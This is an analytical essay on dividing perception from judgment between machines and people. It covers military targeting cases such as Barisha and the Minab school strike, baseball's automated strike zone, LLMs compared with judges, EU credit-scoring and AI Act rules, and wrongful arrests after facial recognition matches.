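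*Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) explains the reasoning at length. It uses "prediction" and "judgment" as the economists do, so prediction includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting where the tank will go. An army's judgment includes setting an operation's objectives and the limits on how soldiers may pursue them. As prediction gets easier, armies will make many more predictions, and each is useful only if somebody has decided what to do about it.

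The argument allows for a lot of automation. How much depends on the quality of the data and on how clear the aims are:

| | Plenty of good data | Little or unreliable data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear aims** | Machines can take over, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, and may lead to attacks on the wrong target |
| **Difficult or disputed aims** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

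Goldfarb and Lindsay think that in war, data is mostly bad and aims are mostly disputed, and that enemies will deliberately make both worse. If software gets good at predicting how to solve a problem, a clever opponent will change the problem, corrupt the data, or try to divide the other side politically.

People can sometimes make judgments in advance. If a commander can specify exactly when a ship's guns should fire at incoming missiles, the machine can apply that one judgment to thousands of cases. This moves power to the top of an organisation. When situations vary too much for this, somebody has to judge each prediction separately, and that person will often be quite junior. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect such soldiers to need political sense, the ability to spot unreliable data and the technical skill to repair the software.

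It is plausible that judgment becomes "more valuable" in the economic sense that an extra hour of careful judgment does more good than before. But it doesn't follow that armies will provide the extra hour, or that the judgment will be any good. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves cite a large body of research on how badly people judge when the stakes are high.

Their argument also requires a fairly clear line between prediction and judgment. An article from CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that this line will blur as commanders come to depend on AI at every level of war. A machine's ranking of ten possible targets, for example, reflects some assumption about what matters, even if an officer makes the final choice.

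Some of their evidence is also out of date. In 2020 they wrote that nearly every impressive achievement in AI was a triumph of prediction, and that machines have no understanding of why their predictions matter. A current language model can produce a decent explanation of why it matters whether a truck is carrying flour or shells. This doesn't show that the model understands the explanation, but an army that wants to automate a decision may do so without settling that question.

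### Five claims about a truck

Suppose a drone's camera films a truck on a road near a front line. Before anyone may lawfully attack it, several different things have to be true:

| Claim | What a sensor can contribute | What is left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Something is there | Nearly everything | How strong the signal must be |
| It is a truck | Nearly everything, in good conditions | Borderline cases |
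| It is military | Markings, weapons, its route and sometimes its load | Whether its use or purpose makes it a military objective |
| Its occupants may lawfully be attacked | Uniforms, weapons and behaviour | Whether they are combatants or are taking a direct part in the fighting |
| The expected civilian harm is not excessive | Who is nearby and how far the blast will reach | How much harm is too much for this gain |

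The first two claims are perception tasks, although each involves a threshold. The last three are legal conclusions that draw on what sensors can detect. Three rules of the law of war govern them. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives and people they may lawfully attack. Precaution requires them to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. Proportionality, as Human Rights Watch (2026) summarizes it, prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians is disproportionate to the expected military gain.

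Whether a truck is a military objective can depend on facts that an image doesn't show. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines military objectives by their nature, location, purpose or use. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its basic rules. An army truck in camouflage paint is military by nature, and a camera can usually recognise one. A bakery's truck carrying shells is military by use, but a camera may not see the shells. "Purpose" refers to how the enemy intends to use the truck later. The treaty also requires that destroying the object would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time, so the same truck can stop being a lawful target without any visible change.

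The legal status of the people inside is separate from that of the truck. A soldier is normally a lawful target unless wounded or surrendering, but a civilian driver is one only while taking a direct part in hostilities. Many lawyers would say that a civilian delivering shells to guns that are firing is taking a direct part, but that one driving shells from a factory to a port is not. The ammunition makes the truck a military objective on both journeys. A machine could correctly identify the truck, the load and the driver each time, and the driver's legal position would still differ between the two.

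Uncertainty also builds up with each step. Suppose the software is 99 percent sure that an object is there and 97 percent sure that the object, if there is one, is a truck. An analyst then gives a 90 percent chance that the truck is military and, if it is, a 90 percent chance that its occupants are lawful targets. The probability that all four claims are true is about 78 percent. An officer who sees "truck, 97 percent" on a screen could easily feel more confident about attacking than 78 percent would justify. As with the roadside camera that reported only "vehicle", the report can be accurate and still leave out the most important facts.

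Better sensors and models can reduce this uncertainty. They might detect a heavy load from how low the truck sits, or connect the truck with an earlier visit to an ammunition store. They can also help with the factual part of proportionality. If there is a 10 percent chance that a bus carrying 30 civilians will be within the blast, and everyone aboard would die, the expected toll is three deaths. But two commanders who agree on that figure, and on what the ammunition would do if it reached the front, can still disagree about whether the harm is excessive, because the law doesn't specify how much military advantage justifies a given number of civilian deaths.

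An army can decide part of this beforehand, for instance by requiring a senior commander to approve any attack expected to kill more than a set number of people. Software can easily apply that limit, but somebody still has to choose it, and it doesn't determine whether a particular target is worth even one death.

Precaution doesn't appear in the table because it concerns the attacker's own effort, and a picture of a truck can't show whether the staff checked enough. If a second pass by the drone would take ten minutes and the truck will reach a crowded town in five, the delay might protect the driver but endanger people in the town. How much evidence the staff need depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, as Rudner argued about scientists.

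This shows only that perceiving the truck is not the same as applying the legal standards. It doesn't prove that a machine couldn't apply them. A force that automates "the perception" and stops at the second claim still leaves people a great deal to do. If it lets software label trucks "hostile", it has automated much more than it may realize.

### The vehicle in Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), most American surveillance was focused on the compound, but software from Project Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed on a road about 300 metres away. The ground commander then called in an attack on the vehicle. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video and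 similar data.

Helicopters hit the vehicle and killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. A third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. He told the American broadcaster NPR that the three had been working at an olive press and that his friends were driving him home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

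The account of Maven's part comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and not from any published official inquiry. If the account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The dispute is over who was in it and whether the commander could lawfully attack them. Nothing in the published account suggests that the software determined either.

But people had missed the vehicle, so without the software there would probably have been no decision to make about it. A radiologist can take time over a mark on a mammogram, but a commander who is already busy has only minutes to respond to a mark on a vehicle near a raid in progress. The commander also had to consider the opposite error of letting the vehicle through, because a carload of armed men reaching the compound could have killed American soldiers.

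This fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument quite well. Easier detection created a new need for judgment but did not provide the time or information for it. Information about the vehicle may have been scarce because most surveillance was pointed at the compound.

Shabibi also reports that civilian harm rose in Somalia after the US military introduced Maven there in December 2017. He found no evidence that the software made attacks safer. But the rise could also reflect more strikes or looser rules for approving them, so it doesn't show that Maven caused the harm. The military keeps secret which strikes used the software, so outsiders can't separate these explanations.

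### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during school hours. Minab's prosecutor put the death toll at 156, including 120 schoolchildren, and UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Amnesty International gives a toll of 168, and Human Rights Watch, in a March statement, at least 175.

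There is now little doubt that the missile was American. Shalev reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the region as head of US Central Command, said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Evidence from Amnesty International indicates that guided weapons hit the school directly, along with 12 buildings in a neighbouring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The school had once been part of that compound.

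The cause of the mistake is less certain. According to Middle East Eye, The New York Times reported, citing people briefed on the investigation, that Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. NOTUS also describes a school "labeled as a military facility" because of reportedly outdated data.

The role of AI is the least understood part of the strike. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Anthropic's language model Claude reportedly helped too. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) calls the school an example of "AI-linked miscalculation" and cites media reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. But the military's wide use of Maven that day doesn't show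 that Maven picked the school, and no official account has explained what AI did, if anything, in the choice of this building. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, reports that the mission concluded US forces had targeted the school on purpose, rather than hitting it by accident with a missile meant for the compound. This is compatible with the reports about old data, because an officer can deliberately aim at a building while wrongly believing it to be a barracks. The attack may still be unlawful, because the attacker has a duty to check what the building is.

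If the reports are right, the error was in the third claim, that the building was military. Someone had reached that conclusion years earlier and stored it in a database, where it looked like a fact. The building was where the record placed it, and the missile apparently hit the building that someone had chosen, so neither a more accurate missile nor a better building detector would have changed the outcome.

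Machine perception might have prevented the strike if someone had instead used it to compare the stored label with recent images. Software can alert a person when a building labeled "barracks" now has a playground, or when children arrive there every morning. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent such harm, and so don't get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that only copies what staff already do can make the same error faster.

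Minab also shows a weakness in Goldfarb and Lindsay's table. They warn that automation is risky when data is poor and aims are clear, and they think people have the advantage when the aims are difficult too. But a person working from a bad record can make the same mistake as a machine. People do better with poor data only if they notice that it is poor and have time to act on it. They can fail at this without AI. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew.

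The pace of the war made it hard to check targets carefully. If checking a target properly takes one person an hour, 1,000 targets need 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour shifts. A force the size of the American one can manage that, and staff presumably prepared many of the targets before the war. But the number of strikes reached 13,000 within a month, and Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence on each target. Easier prediction may well have made an hour of human judgment more useful in Iran, but Feldstein's account suggests that it also left operators less time to exercise that judgment.

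### From recognising to planning

Goldfarb and Lindsay classed planning as work for people and machines together because it mixes prediction with judgment. In 2025, the US Air Force tested the machines' share of this work in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The series began with software that helped people recognise what in a battle needed their attention, then moved on to software that drew up plans for responding.

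In DASH 2, the planning software produced plans within seconds, but Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said afterwards that not all of them were viable. A plan might, for example, rely on a sensor that doesn't work in that day's weather, and a person who reads the plan quickly may not notice.

The results of DASH 3, later that year, were much better. According to the Air Force, the best software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable.

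These figures deserve some caution. The Air Force ran the experiments and published the results itself, and it has an interest in showing that the software works. It compared the best machine results with those of people in general, not with the best human results. The percentages alone don't show how many plans there were, how hard the problems were or how strictly the assessors defined "viable". Participants in an exercise are also given their data and aims, and the enemy doesn't spend months looking for ways to deceive the software. Still, even if a fairer comparison halved the gap between 97 and 48 percent, the software would be well ahead, and the models available now are stronger than those of 2025.

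This is evidence against premise 3. Someone who thinks machines perceive well but are poor at deciding what to do would not have predicted that software would write better battle plans than officers.

The result is less of a problem for Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, because the exercise had clear aims and usable data, the conditions under which they expect machines to do well. Working out whether a plan will succeed is largely prediction, in their sense. But the result suggests that planning involves more prediction and less judgment than their table implies, so people's share of the work may shrink to setting the aims and choosing between the plans.

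Even that smaller share could be difficult. In the 19 minutes that people needed to write one plan, the software could produce at least 19. If each plan independently had a 97 percent chance of being viable, the chance that at least one of the 19 was not would be about 44 percent. A commander would need a way to find any that were not viable. Officers whose own plans were viable only about half the time might be poor at this, although checking a plan is often easier than writing one. Another program might check plans better, but then machine prediction would have replaced some human judgment instead of making it more valuable.

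A plan can also be viable, meaning roughly that it would work, and still be unlawful. An attack on the school in Minab was viable in that sense, since a missile could reach and destroy the building. A higher score on the Air Force's measure would not mean fewer attacks like it unless the assessors also rejected plans whose targets nobody had verified.

A viable plan also doesn't have to serve any larger purpose. Feldstein told O'Connor that targeting systems are built to generate as many strikes as possible and don't address whether more strikes lead to victory. In July, according to Axios, Cooper told the White House that American forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran. In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz.

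## Measuring, finding facts and applying rules in law

In his 2023 year-end report on the federal courts, Chief Justice John Roberts used tennis to explain why he expects courts to keep human judges. He noted that many tournaments had replaced line judges with cameras. He wrote that a line call involves no discretion because "the ball either did or did not hit the line", whereas legal decisions often involve "gray areas" that still need human judgment. The Nation's *John Roberts Thinks Judges Like Him Are Too Important to Be Replaced* quotes the passage and objects that everybody says this a generation before the technology is ready.

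Another passage in Roberts's report doesn't fit the contrast well. "Machines cannot fully replace key actors in court," he wrote, as GZERO Media reported. His example was a judge using clues such as a shaking hand or a quivering voice to decide whether a defendant who speaks before sentencing is sincere. Noticing a shaking hand is a perception task, which the usual division assigns to machines, but Roberts assigned it to people. People also aren't especially good at detecting lies. In experiments that the psychologists Bond and DePaulo reviewed in 2006, participants told lies from truths 54 percent of the time on average, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

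### The automated strike zone

At his 2005 confirmation hearing, Roberts compared judges to baseball umpires, who call balls and strikes, as Howe recalls in *AI won't displace human judges, but will affect judiciary*. Major League Baseball has since automated part of the umpire's job.

When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through an imaginary box called the strike zone, and a ball if it didn't. Four balls let the batter walk to first base. Since the start of the 2026 season, the batter, pitcher or catcher has been able to challenge a call. Cameras then measure where the pitch went, and that measurement decides the call. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one each time it is wrong.

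Tennis already had a painted line for the cameras to use, but baseball had no exact strike zone. Under the old written rule, the zone ran from just below the batter's kneecap to the middle of the torso, in whatever stance the batter took. Umpires didn't follow the rule precisely. Umpire Scorecards, a site that grades umpires, explains in *Automated Balls and Strikes* that it used to count only near-certain errors against them because the zone they called wasn't necessarily the one in the rulebook.

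Officials therefore had to write a new definition. The zone is now a flat rectangle 17 inches wide, the width of home plate. According to Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, its top is at 53.5 percent of the player's height without shoes and its bottom at 27 percent. For a player six feet tall, it runs from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. The cameras check where the ball is as it passes the middle of the plate.

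Each of these choices helps some players and hurts others. A batter who crouched deeply used to get a smaller zone than one of the same height who stood upright, but now both get the same zone. Under the written rule, a pitch that touched the zone anywhere above the plate was a strike. A curveball falling at an angle of 10 degrees drops another inch and a half between the front of the plate and the middle, so a pitch that clips the zone only at the front can now be a ball. Umpire Scorecards notes that the system seems to allow no margin of error, and *MLB 2026* (Passan, 2026) reports that some early challenges were decided by millimetres. Every camera system has some measurement error, so the league has in effect decided to treat the cameras' measurements as the truth.

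By mid-June, players had made 4,452 challenges and won 53.3 percent of them, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*. Catchers won 59 percent and batters 47 percent. Players challenge only the calls they doubt, so these rates don't measure how often umpires are wrong overall. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* found that in the first three weeks, players challenged one ball or strike call in 39. They won 54 percent of those challenges, so the cameras changed about 1.4 percent of calls.

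The new definition of the strike zone may have mattered more than the cameras. Deseret News (2026) reports that a little over a month into the season, batters were walking 9.9 percent of the time, the highest rate since 1950, and connects the increase with a tighter zone. Overturned calls can't explain much of that increase, because they are rare and help pitchers as well as batters. Umpires are probably calling the new zone on pitches that nobody challenges, and players are adapting to it.

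Premise 1, that a perceptual output includes no judgment about what matters, holds fairly well for the cameras because officials made those judgments beforehand, as numbers that anyone can read and dispute. In baseball, the person also answers first and the machine makes the final decision, which is the reverse of the arrangement in a clinic.

### Facts, rules, standards and discretion

Few legal questions are like the new strike zone. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian on a wet road. A court might have to do four different things:

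| Task | Question about the crash | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | How fast was the car going? | Evidence, such as skid marks or a camera |
| Applying a rule | Did the driver break the 45 mph limit? | The speed, and a number lawmakers chose in advance |
| Applying a standard | Did the driver take reasonable care? | The speed, the rain, the traffic, and a view of how careful drivers ought to be |
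| Exercising discretion | What sentence should the driver get? | The harm, the driver's blame and past, and how much weight the judge gives each of them |

A rule leaves the court less to judge, as the new definition did for the umpire. Most of the judgment lies in choosing a limit of 45 instead of 40, and lawmakers do that before anyone crashes. Applying the rule can still be difficult if the fact is hard to find. US federal law sets a minimum sentence of five years for growing 100 or more marijuana plants. If the police have stuffed the plants into bags, an expert has to decide which broken stems belong together before anyone can count the plants, and a difference of two plants could change the grower's sentence by years.

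People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the answer when the law sets a standard. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) presents a paper that calls this "imprecision" and gives it as one reason why judging can't be reduced to computation. Another is novelty, when social or technological change produces facts that the law didn't anticipate. In sentencing, judges also have to weigh things that have no common scale. *A Judge's Attempt at Sentencing Consistency After Booker* describes a judge who has to consider the gravity of the crime, the danger to the public and the chance of rehabilitation, and then turn them into a number of days or years.

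Software might let detailed rules replace some legal standards. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) points out that an algorithm can be far more complex than a traditional legal rule and so can cover more specific situations. For example, a legislature could replace "reasonable care" in driving with a table of speeds for every combination of rain, light and traffic. Somebody would still have to choose the speeds, and the table wouldn't cover kinds of vehicles invented later.

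The four tasks are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. In Balagopalan and colleagues' labeling experiment, people who knew the rule reported different facts than people who didn't.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, tested how language models handle a standard. They asked 26 models for the reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the length of a police traffic stop or the extra cost of a building contract. They also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom gave a reasonable amount and half an ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers, but they varied much less and differed in some consistent ways:

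| Question | People's median answer | Models' median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detaining an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15 percent | 5 percent |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

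Patel and colleagues conclude that models tend to favour governments and companies. For some questions, though, the models may have recited existing rules where people gave their own opinion of what is reasonable. Ninety days is the period in which US immigration law normally requires the government to remove someone after a final order. Nearly all the models said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering, which is the notice many states' laws specify. The models had to answer with only a number, without reasoning, so the study provides little evidence of how they would handle a full case. But the uniformity matters if anyone wants to use chatbots as jurors, because human jurors can argue about what is reasonable, and chatbots that all give the same answer would have no disagreement to discuss.

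### Giving models the judges' cases

Two experiments on real judges made a more direct comparison possible. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case from an international tribunal. They varied whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the papers described the defendant sympathetically. The judges responded to the sympathetic description and hardly at all to precedent, although law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more.

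Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not, as with law students in an earlier run of the experiment. They tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked. They called GPT-4o "a formalist judge", meaning one who follows legal rules strictly and disregards everything else.

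Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters* (2022) that tested rules against standards. Klerman and Spamann had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. In the fictional case, some judges sat in Wyoming, which has a rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. Others sat in South Dakota, which has a standard that the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute applies. The researchers also swapped the roles of Kansas and Nebraska and varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did.

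GPT-5 followed the law in every case, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, according to passages from the paper quoted on Hacker News. The judges did only slightly better than chance, since 61 judges choosing at random between the two states would have got about 30 cases right, and these judges got about 32.

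### Whether stricter judging is better judging

Posner doesn't think his results are a reason to replace judges. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks models learn from published opinions, which contain the "official story" of how judges decide, while the real story also includes experience, politics and a sense of fairness. A Washington Post column, which the law school reprinted in part, said the first experiment showed either the judges' fallibility or their "superior wisdom".

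Posner and Saran define an error as a departure from the law, but they acknowledge that a judge who departs from a surface reading of a standard may be using the discretion it allows. That defence is reasonable in principle, but the accident case gives it little support. If the judges had been bending the law to reach fairer results, they should have favoured the sympathetic side, and Klerman and Spamann found no sign of that. Lutzi's (2023) summary in *Law Matters* reports that judges who were supposed to apply the flexible standard tended to decide by the older rule about the place of the accident. This is even harder to reconcile with the defence, because wise discretion should make judges less mechanical, and these judges departed from the standard by being more so.

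The war crimes case is better for the judges, since sympathy did influence their decisions there. But sympathy for a defendant's character isn't obviously a good reason to decide an appeal about a point of law. The groups were also small, with 32 judges split into four groups of about eight.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the judges because, as a commenter on Hacker News observed, federal judges usually leave technical questions like the choice between two states' laws to their clerks and keep their own time for hard ones. Neither experiment tested the situation where discretion matters most, when following the law strictly would produce a result that nearly everyone finds outrageous, such as fining a driver for speeding to hospital with a dying child. A model that imposed that fine would have made no error by the experiment's definition.

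So premise 3, that machines perceive better than they judge, is weak if judging means applying known law to agreed facts. It is more plausible if judging means knowing when to make an exception, which newer tests have started to measure.

### Sentences and circumstances

*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment and two bad alternatives. One applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and the other relied on grounds that the evidence didn't support. The researchers gave each model the evidence, the possible statutes and similar precedents, then checked which of the three judgments its decision was closest to.

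GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's outcome in 120 of 128 test cases. Of its eight misses, seven leaned towards rigid application of the statute and one towards unsupported grounds. Other commercial models also erred more often towards rigidity, while smaller models with publicly downloadable weights erred more often towards unsupported grounds. Current models therefore still show some of the formalism found in Posner and Saran's experiments, but only in a small share of these cases.

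The results may overstate how well the models perform. GPT-5.6 gave exactly the right sentence in 85 percent of cases, and two human judges would probably not agree that often. All the cases had ended and their recordings were public, so a model could have learned some outcomes in training, although the researchers changed the participants' names.

The same study also bears on premise 2, the claim that a person who gets the machine's report has what they need to judge. Tu and colleagues built a system of cooperating agents around one of the open-weight models. When they replaced the audio recordings with written descriptions, the system's average score across four measures fell by 24 percentage points, more than twice as much as when they removed any other part. The judge in this experiment was a machine, but a human judge who reads a summary instead of hearing a recording could lose the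 same information.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' sentences with the average sentence that judges gave for the same case. Every model deviated less from the average than the judges did. A sentence can match the average and still be wrong, so this result doesn't support the study's suggestion that well-prompted models can be more accurate than judges. If five judges choose 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, a model that answers 6 matches the average exactly, even if the right sentence is 3. The study does show that the models varied less, which has some value by itself, because a defendant can fairly complain if the sentence depends on which judge is free, whatever the right sentence is.

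The explanations that models give are also open to doubt. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) examined European Court of Human Rights cases and found that the quality of a model's reasoning carried "essentially no signal" about whether its prediction matched the court's decision. Posner similarly argued in his lecture that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, though he also thinks judges' published reasons often aren't their real ones.

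### Where AI already drafts decisions

Private arbitration has gone further than the courts. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes outside court, began offering an AI arbitrator for construction cases argued entirely in writing. The software analyses the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews, edits if necessary and signs. The association's head, Bridget McCormack, is a former chief justice of Michigan. In *All rise for JudgeGPT*, Feiner writes that she was used to correcting judges who had failed to consider key evidence, and that software would not run short of time for its cases.

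The AI arbitrator reverses the usual division of labour, in which machines perceive and people judge. The software is used to judge these cases because they are decided on documents alone. There is no witness's demeanour to assess, and people have already inspected the physical evidence, such as a cracked foundation, and written down what they saw.

In public courts, judges mostly use AI behind the scenes. Surveys suggest that a majority of US federal judges use it in some way, according to the University of Chicago Law School's report of Posner's lecture. One appellate judge asked a model whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy and disclosed this in his opinion, though the issue didn't determine the outcome. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, commented on a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal that AI assisted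 his work on a Texas election case. Quoting Senator Grassley, the court wrote that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

A judge who ignores that advice may not face a lawsuit over it. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026) reported in August that judicial immunity covers a judge accused of leaving an order entirely to AI. Immunity normally protects judges from claims for damages, but a higher court can still overturn the order.

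Some critics reject using AI even to interpret legal texts. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) calls this "Potemkin interpretation", a facade, because fluent text isn't enough to make an interpretation legitimate. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026) describes a more accommodating approach: looking for the parts of a court's work where good models could help without violating anyone's right to a fair process. European law already contains two attempts to find such parts.

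### When a credit score is a decision

SCHUFA is a German company whose credit scores estimate how likely people are to repay a debt. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain and delete her data. SCHUFA told her roughly how its scores work but kept the details secret, and argued that it only supplied information while its customers made the decisions.

This argument uses premise 1 as a legal defence. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. If the score was only a report, the lender made the decision and the right didn't apply to SCHUFA.

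In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected the defence. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The EU court also worried about a gap in protection. SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, which would leave the woman without an explanation.

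Under the ruling, a score's legal status depends on how its recipient uses it. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. One refuses everyone below a threshold, while a clerk at the other examines each applicant's income and savings. The score is an automated decision in the first case and probably not in the second. This is a problem for SCHUFA, which may not know how each bank uses the score. But the ruling does address premise 5, that the person who receives the report actually judges, which most rules assume.

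A Court of Justice ruling in February 2025 added to what people can demand. A phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. An applicant can use that information to check for a mistake, such as a debt that belonged to someone else.

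### Preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act draws the line by task. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help courts in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" or in applying the law to facts. The same applies to similar uses in arbitration and other alternatives to court. Developers of high-risk systems must meet requirements for data quality, accuracy and human oversight, among other things. The Act's preamble says AI may support judges, but the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity".

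A system on the high-risk list is exempt from these requirements if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. Under the Act, a system qualifies if it performs "a narrow procedural task", improves work that a person has already completed, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or performs "a preparatory task" to an assessment. A system that profiles individuals can't use the exemption.

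The preamble's examples of narrow procedural tasks include sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates. Its examples of preparatory work include indexing, searching and translation. Many of these tasks are harmless, but a label can strongly affect the outcome of a case. If software sorts an asylum seeker's medical report under "administrative correspondence", the judge may never open it. A search tool that ranks 200 precedents and shows the first ten determines which arguments the judge is likely to consider. Using the tool counts both as "researching the law", which is high-risk, and as preparing for an assessment, which may be exempt.

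How judges use such a tool determines whether it materially influences the outcome. The same was true of banks and the score in the SCHUFA case, where the Court of Justice could ask what the banks had actually done. Under the AI Act, however, the developer assesses the tool's influence before selling it and has to document the assessment, so it has to guess what judges will do with a ranking.

The requirements for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses on this list.

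### Face recognition as a lead

American police forces that use face recognition commonly have a rule that a match is only a lead and that officers must investigate before they arrest anyone. This rule resembles premise 2.

Facial recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the photographs in a database and ranks the most similar ones. An examiner usually picks a candidate from the ranking. A person with a high similarity score may still be unlikely to be the culprit. Suppose the police search 10 million photographs with software that wrongly matches an innocent person once in 100,000 comparisons. About 100 innocent people will match. Even if the culprit matches too, each of the 101 people is very unlikely to be the culprit without other evidence.

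Officers have often sought that other evidence from sources that couldn't provide it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a blurry image from the shop's camera with his old driving licence photo. The police then showed a line-up including the photo to a security contractor, who picked Williams. The contractor had seen the thief only in the same video. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody for a crime he hadn't committed.

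The line-up added very little as a human check on the machine. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone comparing his photo with the video would have noticed the resemblance too. A real eyewitness has much the same problem, since an innocent person chosen by software from millions will often look more like the culprit than the others in the line-up. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after facial recognition software matched her to a suspect and the victim picked her from photographs. She was eight months pregnant, and the victim had not described a pregnant woman.

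In these cases, the officers had access to facts that would have exposed the error. Any of them could see that Woodruff was pregnant. Nijeer Parks was about 30 miles from the crime when it happened, but police in New Jersey arrested him in 2019 after a false match, and he spent ten days in jail. Automation bias may explain some of this, but officers with heavy caseloads also have a reason to stop looking once they have a suspect.

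The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after face recognition matches without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. It counted at least eight wrongful arrests. The true number is hard to know, because many departments don't tell defendants that they used the software, and the Post could examine only departments that kept and released detailed records.

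Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams, which binds only that city, replaced the vague idea of a lead with something closer to a rule. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. Before they show a suspect's photo to a witness, they need independent and reliable evidence connecting the suspect to the crime, such as a phone record that places the suspect at the scene.

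## How the line has moved since the 1950s

A detective with a face recognition match and a radiologist with a marked mammogram both have to judge what a machine has perceived. For much of the twentieth century, researchers expected the opposite. In the 1950s they thought people perceived far better than machines, and by the 1970s some had concluded that people should do the perceiving and a formula should draw the conclusions.

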